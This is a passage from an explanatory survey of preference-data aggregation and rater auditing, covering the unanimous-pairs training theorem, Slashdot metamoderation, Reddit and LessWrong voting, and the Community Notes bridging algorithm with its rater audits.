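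An exact solution needs much more information. Shirali and colleagues proved that if the developer can get one label from every type on every pair, training only on the unanimous pairs will lead to the best policy for the average reward, given enough data. Like filtering, this discards contested items, but it works because the odds of unanimous agreement reflect how strongly each type prefers one response to the other. In the summary example, Type 1 prefers long to medium by 3 points, while Types 2 and 3 prefer medium by 1 point each. Because Bradley–Terry choices are partly random, all three will sometimes agree by chance. They agree on long 6.9% of the time and on medium 2.5% of the time. The ratio is e, or about 2.7, which corresponds to a combined lead of one point for long (3 − 1 − 1).

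The developer throws away about 91% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues proved that methods of this kind cannot avoid this loss if there are more than three types, choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the training penalty depends on a pair of answers only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models give them. Under these conditions, any penalty that reliably leads to the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer who wants to use those pairs has to accept an approximate result or give up this form of direct training.

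The method also relies on people being somewhat inconsistent. If each type always chose the summary it valued more, the three would never agree when choosing between the long and medium summaries, leaving nothing to learn from. The theorem doesn't justify ordinary filtering either, where three or four raters happen to agree and the developer doesn't know which viewpoints they represent.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-pairs method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the directly trained model's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which costs nothing with simulated users but could require many rounds of labeling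 per pair with paid raters. As an alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores and using the result to relabel the data. This uses the contested pairs, but the developer must first find out which raters belong to which type, then train and store several models.

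## Voting and metamoderation records from Slashdot and Reddit

Online forums had to audit their raters long before AI companies did. Members vote on one another's comments, and the votes help decide which comments other readers see. These voters are unpaid and judge single comments, while AI companies hire raters to choose between two answers, but both kinds of judgment raise the same difficulty. A vote against a comment may mean that the comment is poor or that the voter disagrees with it.

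### How Slashdot's two layers worked

Slashdot is a technology news site. In 2003, it had about a third of a million visitors a day, and the median story drew 257 comments. *Slash(dot) and Burn* (Lampe and Resnick, 2004) describes the system that sorted these comments. Every comment had a score from −1 to 5, usually starting at 1, and readers could hide comments below a score of their choice. By default, the site showed replies in full only if they scored 4 or higher.

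Slashdot users with high "karma", a reputation score, could become moderators. The site gave each moderator five points at a time, to use within three days. Each point raised or lowered one comment's score by one, and the moderator had to pick a reason from a list that included "Insightful", "Funny", "Offtopic" and "Troll". The site's guide, *Moderation and Metamoderation*, says that moderators should promote more than they demote and that disagreement is "not a valid reason" to mark a comment down.

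In the second layer, metamoderation, other users could review these decisions if their accounts were among the oldest 92.5% on the site. They saw the comment and the moderator's reason and marked the decision fair or unfair. Slashdot used the verdicts to remove bad moderators from the pool and give good ones more points, but the verdicts did not change the comment's score. If a moderator had marked a comment down unfairly, another moderator had to use a point to raise it again.

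Metamoderators judge whether a decision was fair, not whether they would have made it themselves. According to the guide, a metamoderator who would have chosen "Informative" over "Insightful" should still mark the decision fair. In principle, this allows more dissent than consensus-based auditing or X's Community Notes, which penalizes raters for disagreeing with the outcome.

### What the logs contain

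Lampe and Resnick analyzed Slashdot logs from May 31 to July 30, 2003. In that time, 24,069 users made 293,608 moderations, and 18,799 users made 1,576,937 metamoderations, about five per moderation.

Metamoderators agreed with 92% of the decisions they reviewed. They agreed with 94% of positive decisions but only 77% of negative ones, so they objected to negative decisions almost four times as often. Most moderators drew an occasional objection, and 14% drew none. For 453 moderators, about 2% of the pool, more than half of the verdicts were objections.

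When at least two-thirds of metamoderators called a negative moderation decision unfair, another moderator reversed it only 40% of the time. The rate was 57% for comments with a score of 4 but 25% for those at −1. Lampe and Resnick suspected that moderators paid less attention to low-scoring comments, which many of them would have hidden from view.

### Good judgment or a shared outlook

Lampe and Resnick asked whether a large community could share norms about good comments, or whether tastes differed so much that each reader would need personal recommendations. They concluded that the community had a broad but imperfect consensus. The 92% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because metamoderators saw each decision before judging it, and someone who clicked "fair" every time would have agreed with every moderator.

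The moderators' own votes suggest more disagreement. Of the comments that received any moderation, 15% had both positive and negative votes, but 48% had only one vote and so could not have had both. Among comments with at least two votes, about 29% (15/52) had both. Even this figure is hard to interpret, since moderators could see the current score and might lower a good comment because they thought a score of 5 was too high.

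Metamoderators also came from the community whose standards they enforced, and two-thirds of them posted comments during the same two months. Moderators needed karma, which users earned partly by writing comments that moderators marked up, so people with popular opinions may have found it easier to become moderators.

Moderator mistakes and disagreement among members can produce the same overall rate of decisions called fair. In a community where everyone has the same standards and moderators make the wrong decision 8% of the time, metamoderators who spot every mistake will call 92% of decisions fair. In a second community, nobody makes mistakes, but a quarter of decisions concern something on which members are split 80/20, and metamoderators call a decision unfair whenever it goes against their own outlook. On those decisions, a random moderator and metamoderator share an outlook 68% of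 the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so the overall rate is also 92% (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.68).

In the second community, metamoderators approve 95% of a careful majority moderator's decisions but only 80% of an equally careful minority moderator's. A majority moderator who makes the wrong decision a tenth of the time still gets 86% approval, so a careless member of the majority can outscore a careful dissenter, as in the Dawid–Skene example with ten raters.

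The count of 453 unpopular moderators is therefore a poor measure of either bad moderation or dissent. Some may have been vandals, and others may have held opinions that most of the site disliked. In the imaginary community, a fifth of moderators belong to the minority, yet none of them would fall below 50%. Lampe and Resnick suggested having a random sample of users rate comments to check how often the system reached the right score. This would have been a good test of whether moderators followed the community's norms, but it would not have distinguished a minority's norms from mistakes. Distinguishing them would require checking whether the same metamoderators kept objecting to the same kinds of decision.

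The lower agreement on negative decisions also has several possible explanations. Moderators may have marked down opinions they disliked, although the guide told them not to. Metamoderators may have been more reluctant to approve a penalty than a reward. Negative labels may also have been harder to apply. For example, Slashdot defines a troll as a comment intended to provoke, so a moderator has to guess the writer's intent.

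### Reddit's single downvote

Reddit, a site of thousands of forums called subreddits, collects less information with each vote. Users vote a comment up or down anonymously, without giving a reason, and nobody reviews the vote. Under the site's etiquette, quoted in *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online* (2021), users should not downvote an acceptable post "because you do not personally like it".

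Some subreddits remind users when they vote not to downvote out of disagreement. Users of r/excel who try to downvote a post see a box that reads "this is NOT a disagree button", according to *Characterizing Scalability Issues in Spreadsheet Software using Online Forums* (2018). On r/unpopularopinion, users are supposed to upvote opinions they consider unpopular, but a moderator quoted in *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) called voting rules "inherently unenforceable" because votes are anonymous.

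These reminders suggest that people often downvote what they disagree with, but they don't show how often. Studies of users suggest the same tendency. Graham and Rodriguez (2021), in *The Sociomateriality of Rating and Ranking Devices on Social Media*, examined how Reddit users talk about voting. Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023), in *Upvotes?*, summarize that study as finding that users rarely vote as the guidelines dictate.

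*Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (Magu, Mathan Kumar et al., 2024) reports interviews with 20 people who posted in subreddits about gun politics. The interviewees hesitated to contradict a group's norms because they feared losing karma and their peers' approval. They also worried about mass downvoting, which can make Reddit collapse a comment so that fewer people read it. The interviews are good evidence that people expect downvotes for dissent, at least on a topic as divisive as guns, but weaker evidence of why voters downvote, since the interviewees were describing other people's motives.

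Reddit's public records can't show whether a comment's low score reflects disagreement or low quality. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) notes that the site shows a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, but not either count. A score of zero could mean that nobody voted or that 50 people voted each way. The paper also warns that a downvote reflects one subreddit's idea of quality and that people elsewhere may think the comment is fine.

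### Comparing votes with the quality of the text

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) uses fuller records from four other sites: CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. The data cover about 140 million votes on 42 million comments and include who voted on whom.

In one study of whether votes tracked quality, crowd workers read the text of 171 comments without seeing the authors' names. Ten workers rated each comment, marking it "good" if a user would want to read it or it contributed to the discussion, and "bad" otherwise. The share of "good" ratings accounted for only 12% of the variation in the comments' share of upvotes.

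The researchers also trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its text alone. The predictions matched the workers' judgments about twice as well as the actual votes did (25% against 12%), even though the model was trained on votes. This is probably because votes also depend on information the model wasn't given, such as who wrote the comment.

Those other influences need not include disagreement. Voters had read the rest of the conversation and the workers had not, so a sharp reply might have looked pointless to the workers. The model's estimate of text quality can also partly reflect the community's viewpoint. If Breitbart's readers regularly downvote a political phrase, the model can learn to predict a low score for any comment that contains it.

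Cheng and colleagues next paired commenters whose comments had almost the same predicted quality, but where voters had received one well and the other badly, and followed each person's next three comments. On CNN, when commenters who had been received badly posted again in the same thread, their share of upvotes was 48 percentage points lower than the text predicted. The effect was much weaker in other threads. Disagreement would produce this pattern, because someone who keeps defending an unpopular opinion in one thread keeps meeting the same opponents. A personal quarrel would produce it too, and the researchers acknowledged that a better text model might shrink the gap.

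Their analysis of voters is more informative. For comments with at least ten votes, they mapped how the voters had voted on one another during the previous 30 days. The voters formed the clearest camps when a comment's votes were evenly split. People in the same camp had tended to upvote one another, and votes between the two camps were rarest. This held on all four sites.

Careless voting would not produce camps, because random slips don't depend on whom a voter supported before. The camps could rest on friendship as well as opinion, but they suggest that an even split on these sites often reflected a division between groups. A developer would probably be wrong to treat either side as noisy raters.

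### How people react to downvotes

If people change what they write to avoid downvotes, later votes will capture less of the original disagreement. In a paper for the *Journal of Marketing Research*, Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram studied how Reddit users react to downvotes. They followed 17,525 users for 61 days and collected nearly two million comments, according to *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026).

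People with controversial opinions may attract more downvotes and also post more, so simply comparing downvotes with posting would be misleading. The researchers therefore relied on people's tendency to focus on the first digit of a number. A fall in karma from 101 to 99 is more noticeable than a fall from 102 to 100, although both are losses of two points. Users with the more noticeable fall were more likely to post again than users with an equal but less noticeable one. They also kept posting in the communities that had downvoted them. Fong suggests they were trying to win back their karma.

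This seems to contradict the gun-policy interviewees, who said fear of downvotes kept them out of opposing communities. Both can be true, because the logs cover people who had already posted and omit the comments the interviewees said they never wrote. The topic may matter too. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension*, an account of an earlier version of the study, notes that the researchers left open whether the results would hold for subjects such as politics and religion.

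The study also found that when a strongly worded comment's score fell below zero, its author tended to write less intensely the next time the topic came up. The study measured the emotional strength of the wording, so an author could have become more polite without changing position, or begun to hide an unpopular opinion. The researchers asked whether a site where everyone moved towards moderate opinions would itself be an echo chamber.

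Cheng and colleagues had also found that people posted more often after a bad reception (about 30% more, compared with 20% after a good one), but by the study's measure the text got worse. The two studies measured different things on different sites, and neither recorded why anyone cast a downvote.

### Separate votes for merit and agreement

Some sites have removed the downvote. In *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026) found that reviews became fewer but better when a restaurant review platform did so. Evidence from political discussion is less favorable to removing votes entirely. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues analyzed 155 million comments in 55 political subreddits and found that discussion was most demagogic, meaning that it oversimplified issues and divided people into "us" and "them", where there was no voting at all. This association may not show what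 voting itself does, but it is a reason to try improving votes before abandoning them.

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, split the vote in two. Habryka, one of its developers, argued for this in *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*. He often wanted to upvote a comment to encourage its author and downvote it because the argument was flawed. He also argued that comments supporting what readers already believe have a strong advantage when there is only one vote. The forum tested a new system in *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022) and extended it to all new comment threads that June.

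Each comment now has one score for overall merit and another for agreement. Only the merit score affects the author's karma and the order of comments. Suppose ten readers all think a comment is well argued, but seven disagree with it. With a single vote, if those seven downvoted to express disagreement and the other three upvoted, the comment would score −4. With two votes, it can score +10 for merit and −4 for agreement. Slashdot's moderators could not separate the two because every reason on their list came with a fixed vote up or down.

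The system works only if voters keep the two judgments separate, and there is little data on whether they do. The best comparison comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, which adopted the same system later in 2022. A post there, *overall karma vs agreement karma*, plotted the two scores against each other and reported a "strong relationship" with four types of outlier, but gave no correlation coefficient.

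Readers of the post offered competing explanations. People may overrate comments they agree with, which is the problem the second vote was supposed to solve. Or true comments may be both more useful and easier to agree with, in which case the scores should be correlated. Both scores are also totals, so if most votes are positive, a comment that more people read will tend to score higher on both. Votes from users with more karma count for more, which makes it harder to infer how many people agreed.

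A better test would compare the two votes that the same person cast on the same comment. If people who disagreed with a comment upvoted it about as often as people who agreed, the second button would be separating agreement from judgments of quality. If they almost never upvoted it, a developer who copied the design for preference data, asking raters separately whether an answer is competent and whether they like it, could expect nearly the same label from both questions.

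## Community Notes: separating viewpoint from helpfulness and auditing the raters

LessWrong lets readers vote separately on quality and agreement. Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X (formerly Twitter), collects one rating per note from each rater and tries to separate the two using the rater's history.

Twitter launched the program in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteer contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to the public only if an algorithm scores it as helpful. Because X publishes the code and the ratings, outsiders can rerun the scoring and study how the system treats raters who dissent.

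### How the model explains a rating

In the early pilot, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large enough group with one outlook could pass a note alone. The designers wanted notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful. As Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall in *The Making of Community Notes*, they tried several kinds of algorithm before settling on bridging, which gives credit for approval from raters who usually disagree.

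Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model. It turns ratings into numbers (1 for "helpful", 0 for "not helpful" and, in later versions, 0.5 for "somewhat helpful") and predicts each one as a sum of four terms:

rating = μ + h_u + i_n + f_u × g_n

μ is the average rating across the program. h_u is the leniency of rater u, which is high for someone who likes most notes. i_n is the helpfulness of note n, the score that decides whether the public sees the note. In the last term, f_u is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints and g_n is the note's position on the same scale. If the two positions have the same sign, the model predicts a higher rating. If they have opposite signs, it predicts a lower one.

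The algorithm infers raters' positions from their ratings, without being told their politics. It adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions are as close as possible to the actual ratings, and raters who repeatedly disagree get positions with opposite signs. Goyal and colleagues call the resulting scale "ideology".

Suppose eight raters are at +1 and two are at −1, and all ten rate two notes:

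| | Raters at +1 who like it | Raters at −1 who like it | Average rating | Fitted helpfulness | Fitted position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.8 | 0.875 | −0.125 |

These figures leave out the overall average, leniency and regularization (a penalty on large values). Raters at +1 give note A an average of 1 and raters at −1 give it 0, so i + g = 1 and i − g = 0, which makes i and g both 0.5. For note B, i + g = 0.75 and i − g = 1, so its helpfulness, i, is 0.875.

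Helpfulness in this example is the midpoint between the two camps' averages, so the two raters at −1 together count as much as the eight at +1. A majority vote would pass both notes by 8 to 2. The Dawid–Skene model would also lower its estimate of the two dissenters' accuracy because they rejected note A, whereas the Community Notes model attributes that rejection to the note's position.

Real scores are lower, since the overall average and the raters' leniency account for part of each rating. In 2022, a note needed a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to appear in public. Notes that scored −0.08 or less were labeled "not helpful", and notes in between stayed at "needs more ratings".

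Regularization makes one-sided support count for even less. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty on helpfulness at five times the penalty on positions (0.15 against 0.03), so the model explains ratings through viewpoint as much as it can. Suppose only raters at +1 have seen a note and they all like it. Their ratings determine the sum of the note's helpfulness and position, but not how that sum is divided. The division with the smallest penalty gives five-sixths to position, so helpfulness can't exceed one-sixth of the sum, however many more raters from that side like the note.

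The same penalties pull the positions of people who have rated few notes towards zero. Goyal and colleagues point out that such raters look neutral whatever they believe, so their approval counts as evidence of broad appeal. *Gaming Consensus* reports that coordinated raters can sometimes make a weak note look broadly popular, and that X has deployed countermeasures.

When the camps can't agree on any note, readers see none, even if one is accurate. Baxter and colleagues accept this because they doubt that a note without cross-camp support would change many minds. That reasoning suits an optional label under a post better than a chatbot, which usually has to answer even when no answer would please both camps.

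### Testing the notes on readers

Wojcik and colleagues, all Twitter employees, surveyed users outside the program to test whether bridging chose better notes. Every respondent saw a potentially misleading tweet. A randomly chosen control group saw only the tweet, while a treatment group also saw a note. The researchers asked both groups whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet with its note and rated how helpful the note was.

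The December 2021 survey had 7,387 respondents and used 38 notes, drawn from the top choices of eight candidate algorithms. Notes that passed the old 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, compared with 41% for notes chosen by the bridging model. Respondents also found the bridging model's notes more helpful than the alternatives, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

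A second survey, in April 2022, had 15,935 respondents and 46 new notes, all chosen by the bridging model. The notes reduced agreement with the tweets by 26%, with no significant difference between the parties.

The 41% is probably too high, because the team used the December survey to pick its algorithm, and the best score in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck. The April survey avoids that problem, although its lower figure may partly reflect the inclusion of notes that scored below the threshold for public display. But it included no notes chosen by the 84% rule, so it can't show whether bridging works better than a vote count. The evidence for bridging's advantage rests on 38 notes and is much weaker than the evidence that notes inform readers.

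The result also depended on the question. The researchers found no significant effect when they asked whether the tweet was accurate rather than whether respondents agreed with its claim. They suspect that some people accept a correction but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

Even with bridging, nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. The model selects notes that contributors with different viewpoints agree are helpful, but those contributors may still differ from members of the public who share their politics.

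Twitter then ran an experiment on the site itself. Users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the tweets than users who did not. The experiment again compared notes with no notes, so it can't show how much bridging contributed.

### Auditing raters by agreement

The Community Notes model treats disagreement along its main scale as a difference in viewpoint, but Twitter still judged individual raters by how often they agreed with the outcome.

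The scoring included one such audit. After fitting the model once, the algorithm gave each note a provisional label and calculated how often each rater's early ratings had matched those labels. It then discarded raters whose match rate was below 66% and fitted the model again. Only ratings made before a note received its label counted, so raters could not improve their scores by copying the label. The algorithm also excluded contributors whose own notes had scored poorly. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings, according to Wojcik and colleagues. The production algorithm combined bridging with a severe form of consensus-based auditing, and the April survey could not separate the effects of the two.

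In September 2022, Twitter added a public score called Rating Impact. Twitter's announcement said new contributors would start at zero and need five points before they could write notes. Under the rule quoted by Social Media Today, a contributor who rates a note before it has a status gains impact if the rating matches the status the note later reaches, and loses impact if the rating is the opposite. Anyone could still rate notes, so the score mattered most to people who wanted to write them.

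Slashdot's metamoderators could approve a decision they would not have made themselves, but Rating Impact does not allow for this. It still penalizes minority raters less than an audit by majority vote would, because it compares ratings with the bridging model's result and ignores notes the model leaves undecided. If note A stays at "needs more ratings", neither its eight supporters nor its two opponents gain or lose anything. Raters are more likely to lose Rating Impact when they dislike a note that both camps like, or when they oppose a partisan note that passes because the model estimated its supporters' positions incorrectly.

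### How an audit can change the ratings

Filters like those used for HelpSteer2 remove dissent after raters have expressed it. An audit that raters know about can also keep them from expressing it, since anyone who wants to write notes has a reason to guess what the group will decide. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, model the result as a compromise:

reported rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

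ρ is the weight that raters give to their own opinion. Suppose a rater would honestly give a note 0.2 but expects the group to settle on 0.8. With ρ = 0.7, the rater reports 0.38. With ρ = 0.4, the report is 0.56, and a "no" has become a lukewarm "yes".

The researchers prove that if raters compromise in this way, the algorithm will misjudge the helpfulness of at least some notes, even with unlimited data. Under further assumptions, it will also underestimate the size of the minority, because minority raters near the center will seem to belong to the majority. The proofs assume that raters conform at least as much on controversial notes as on others. Raters may well feel more exposed on controversial notes, but they will also find the outcome harder to predict.

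### Ratings before and after September 2022

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for conformity in the records by rerunning the public algorithm for every week from June 2022 to May 2023. They treated October 1, 2022 as the date Rating Impact took effect.

| | Before October 1 | After October 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side of the scale | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between viewpoint alignment and ratings (1,202 earlier users) | 0.79 | 0.53 |
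| Tweets whose first note became "helpful", controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Tweets whose first note became "helpful", other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Mean squared error when predicting next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

The minority is whichever side of the scale has fewer raters. It shrank and moved towards the center, and its average distance from zero fell from 0.52 to 0.41.

The correlation comes from people who rated notes both before and after the change. Alignment is the product of the rater's position and the note's, so a high correlation means that viewpoint predicts ratings well. The drop in correlation suggests that these people followed their viewpoint less closely after the change, but it is measured across the whole group, so it doesn't show that the minority in particular did so.

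Controversial notes fell behind the others by every classification the researchers used. By their main one, the success rate doubled for controversial topics and tripled for other topics. The gap widened by 8.8 percentage points in the 12 weeks after October 1 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1). The topic classification was rough. The researchers counted the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial but climate and the environment as uncontroversial, and their main classifier could not assign a topic to 64% of the notes. When language models assigned the topics, the success rate of controversial notes fell sharply. It also fell, from 14.3% to 8.0%, when the researchers defined a controversial note as one whose position was far from zero, although the 14.3% figure is very uncertain.

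Another comparison tracked 1,052 earlier contributors individually. Minority raters' share of ratings on controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's, but their total number of ratings did not fall. They seem more to have avoided controversial notes than to have rated them insincerely. A contributor can earn five points by rating easy notes honestly, which leaves the algorithm with fewer minority ratings for the notes that most need them.

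### Other explanations for the change

Rating Impact was one of many changes that autumn. Twitter announced it together with plans to admit more contributors and show notes to more people. Poynter (2022) reported that notes became public across the United States in early October. Elon Musk bought Twitter the same month and laid off much of its trust and safety staff, according to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). After the takeover, the company changed the algorithm to catch more low-quality notes, Gizmodo reported in *Elon Musk Praises Improved ‘Community Notes’ as Community Flags His Fake News*. The study has no comparison group of contributors who experienced these other changes without Rating Impact.

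Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Twitter loosened its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. This could explain the gap between topics even if people rated notes the same way as before. If uncontroversial notes tend to score just below the threshold and controversial ones well below it, the notes that qualify after the threshold is lowered will mostly be uncontroversial. But a lower threshold alone can't explain why the success rate of controversial notes fell under the other classifications. It also can't directly explain the shift in raters' positions, because the researchers calculated those with the same code for every week.

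New contributors could explain that shift, because positions are relative and many newcomers joining can move everyone else's position even if nobody changes their mind. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing earlier users with people who joined between October and January. Only the earlier users had experienced a change of rules, so only they should have changed their behavior. Over that period, the earlier users moved 0.049 towards the majority on average, about a tenth of the minority's usual distance from the center, while the newcomers hardly moved.

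This is the best comparison in the study, but it has three weaknesses:

- It is unclear when the rule began to apply to earlier users. Twitter's September announcement described the five-point requirement as one for new contributors. Weatherbed (2022) reported in late December that Twitter would now require all contributors to unlock writing, which was only days before the comparison ended.
- Newcomers had the strongest reason to conform, since they had to earn the right to write from the start. Yet about half of them were on the minority side, compared with less than a third of the earlier users. They may have conformed and still ended up there because they came from a different population, but the data can't show this.
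- The size of the shift depends on the version of the algorithm. With the code from December 2022, the share of earlier users on the minority side fell by 6.6 percentage points. With code from 2025, it fell by 3.0.

The change of ownership may have affected who stayed and what they rated. Departures can't explain the falling correlation, because it was measured in the same 1,202 people, but those people were rating different notes by then. If the new subjects divided them differently, a single scale of viewpoints would predict their ratings less well. The algorithm's prediction error was 76% higher after October 1. Alimohammadi and colleagues count this as a sign of strategic rating, but new subjects and new people could equally explain it. If raters had all started following an outcome they could foresee, their ratings should arguably have become easier to predict.

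The records are consistent with the conformity explanation but don't establish it, and the evidence that Rating Impact in particular has an effect is weak. X could settle the question by randomly choosing whose ratings count towards earning the right to write notes. Researchers might also learn something from the existing data by comparing people's ratings shortly before and after their fifth point, after which the pressure to agree should ease.

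### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose an audit that does not reward agreement. It first fits the usual model and calculates each rater's residuals, the differences between actual and predicted ratings. It averages the squares of these residuals to get the rater's variance. It then fits the model again, weighting each rater by one divided by that variance, so raters with smaller residuals count for more.

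In the example with notes A and B, the model uses the position of the raters at −1 to predict both of their ratings exactly, so their dissent on note A doesn't lower their weight. For note B, the ratings from the six raters at +1 who like both notes differ from the prediction by 0.25, while the ratings from the two who reject it differ by 0.75. Those two therefore have nine times the variance of the other six and one ninth of the weight. This weighting penalizes them for departing from their camp's usual pattern, whether they were careless or had noticed something the others missed.

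The researchers tested the method on ratings from mid-2023 to mid-2024 by predicting each week's ratings from those of earlier weeks. The median error was 28% lower than with the standard algorithm, but the mean error was only 5.7% lower. The method apparently improved predictions for typical ratings much more than for those the model already predicted badly, which would include unusual opinions.

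They also prove that these weights give the most precise helpfulness estimates of any weights of this kind, assuming everyone rates honestly. Whether the new audit would lead people to rate more honestly is a separate question, as the researchers acknowledge.

Goyal and colleagues object that this general approach rewards predictable partisans. It also rewards someone who always clicks "helpful", because the leniency term accounts for the habit. A thoughtful rater whose opinions don't fit on one scale has larger residuals and loses influence. When the researchers calculated similar weights for 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the weights rose sharply with a rater's distance from the center. Their formula differs slightly from that of Alimohammadi and colleagues, but the reasoning applies to both.

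### Weighting raters by how well they track quality

The alternative from Goyal and colleagues adds one number per rater, a sensitivity to quality:

rating = μ + h_u + s_u × i_n + f_u × g_n

In the standard model, s_u is 1 for everyone. Here, the algorithm removes the overall average, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint from each rating, then measures how closely the remainder, d, follows the estimated helpfulness of the notes. Without regularization, the formula is:

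s_u = (sum of d × i_n) / (sum of i_n²), or zero if that is negative

The sums run over the notes the person has rated. A pure partisan's ratings depend only on viewpoint, so d is unrelated to helpfulness and s_u is close to zero. The residual method could give the same partisan one of the highest weights.

The methods conflict because they have different aims. A predictable partisan's ratings are useful for forecasting other ratings and are good evidence of a note's political leaning, but they are nearly useless for finding notes that appeal to both camps. Community Notes exists to find such notes, so the objection from Goyal and colleagues is serious, and lowering prediction error does not resolve it.

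Sensitivity seems to be a stable trait. When the researchers split each person's ratings in half at random and estimated sensitivity from each half, the two estimates correlated at 0.41 overall and 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings. Sensitivity was almost unrelated to how extreme a rater's position was (a correlation of −0.075).

The new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy, so it can assess new notes sooner. Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy by estimating notes' helpfulness from small samples of their ratings and comparing these estimates with later ones based on many more. But they compared each method's early estimates only with its own later ones, so a method that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also do well, as they acknowledge.

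They therefore ran simulations in which they knew each note's true quality. The bad raters were partisans, people who rated at random and people who always gave the same rating. With 30% bad raters, the error in estimated quality fell from 0.194 to 0.143. The simulations did not include careful raters who applied a standard missing from the model.

### Dissent on a scale the model lacks

To see what would happen to such a rater, suppose the model has already removed the effects of politics and leniency, leaving a score of +0.5 for a note that a rater likes and −0.5 for one the rater dislikes. Nine in ten raters judge a note by whether it has good sources, and the rest judge it by whether it is clearly written. Each quality appears in half the notes, independently of the other and of politics.

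The average score is then 0.5 for notes with good sources and clear writing, 0.4 for good sources and unclear writing, −0.4 for poor sources and clear writing, and −0.5 for notes with neither. If the algorithm takes these averages as the notes' helpfulness, the three audits give the following results:

| Rater | Ratings that match the outcome | Weight from residuals | Sensitivity to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
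| Judges sources carefully | 100% | 200 | 1.10 |
| Judges sources but gets a random fifth wrong | 80% | 5.4 | 0.66 |
| Judges clarity carefully | 50% | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 2.2 | 0 |

All three audits rank the careless rater above the careful one who values clarity. Agreement with the outcome doesn't distinguish the clarity rater from someone flipping a coin, and the residual weights barely do. Sensitivity separates the two slightly better at first. But once the algorithm re-estimates the notes' helpfulness with the new weights, clarity counts for less in the estimates, and the clarity rater's sensitivity falls from 0.12 to about 0.01.

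In practice the penalty would be milder, because regularization pulls every rater's sensitivity towards 1. In the fit to real data, only 1% of raters had less than 0.48 times the standard influence. But regularization wouldn't change the order of the raters, so the method by Goyal and colleagues still penalizes dissent that its scale of viewpoints can't represent.

The researchers consider whether sensitivity might just measure conformity. They answer that the viewpoint term absorbs ideological disagreement, and that an expert who spots a flaw will gain influence once later ratings confirm it. Their answer holds for someone who is right about a fact before others are. It doesn't help the clarity rater, because the people who judge by sources have made no mistake and have no reason to change their minds.

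How much this matters depends on how many stable differences a single scale misses. Goyal and colleagues defend using one scale on the grounds that one dimension accounts for over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. They also warn that a typical contributor rates fewer than 1% of notes, too few to estimate many positions reliably. In the small 2022 pilot, Wojcik and colleagues found that a second scale reduced prediction error by only about 4%.

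In the 2024 data, a second scale seems to improve the model more than it did before. Goyal and colleagues report that adding one cut the standard model's error on ratings it had not seen by about 13%, from 0.082 to 0.071. Adding sensitivity to the one-scale model cut the error by only 2.6%. A second scale can partly imitate sensitivity, since both multiply a number for the rater by a number for the note, but adding sensitivity to the two-scale model still cut the error by a further 2.2%. Most of the improvement from the second scale must therefore have come from something else, probably a consistent difference between raters that the first scale did not capture. The researchers did not identify the source.

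If the second scale captured clarity, the clarity rater would no longer look careless. But a note would then need to satisfy raters at both ends of that scale to score well, which may leave fewer notes to show. Extra scales can only capture differences that many raters share and that affect many notes. Someone with a rarer standard would still look like someone rating at random, and telling the two apart would take other evidence, such as whether the person rates the same note the same way twice.

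## Comparisons between raters: what they disagree about and who dissents

Forum votes and ratings of notes show that dissent can follow a pattern, but those voters and raters were not choosing between chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues compared individual raters' labels in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and in about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Because HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer instead of choosing between them, the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and any larger difference as a significant one.

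A pair counted as having diverging preferences if raters picked different winners and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it, so those raters probably weren't just struggling to tell two similar answers apart.

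The gap between 39% and 24% is partly due to the number of raters. If one person in five prefers the less popular answer, a random group of three will split on 48% of such pairs and a group of four on 59%. But kappa, which doesn't depend on group size in this way, was also lower in MultiPref (0.268 against 0.389), so its raters seem to have agreed less.

### Length, format and unclear prompts

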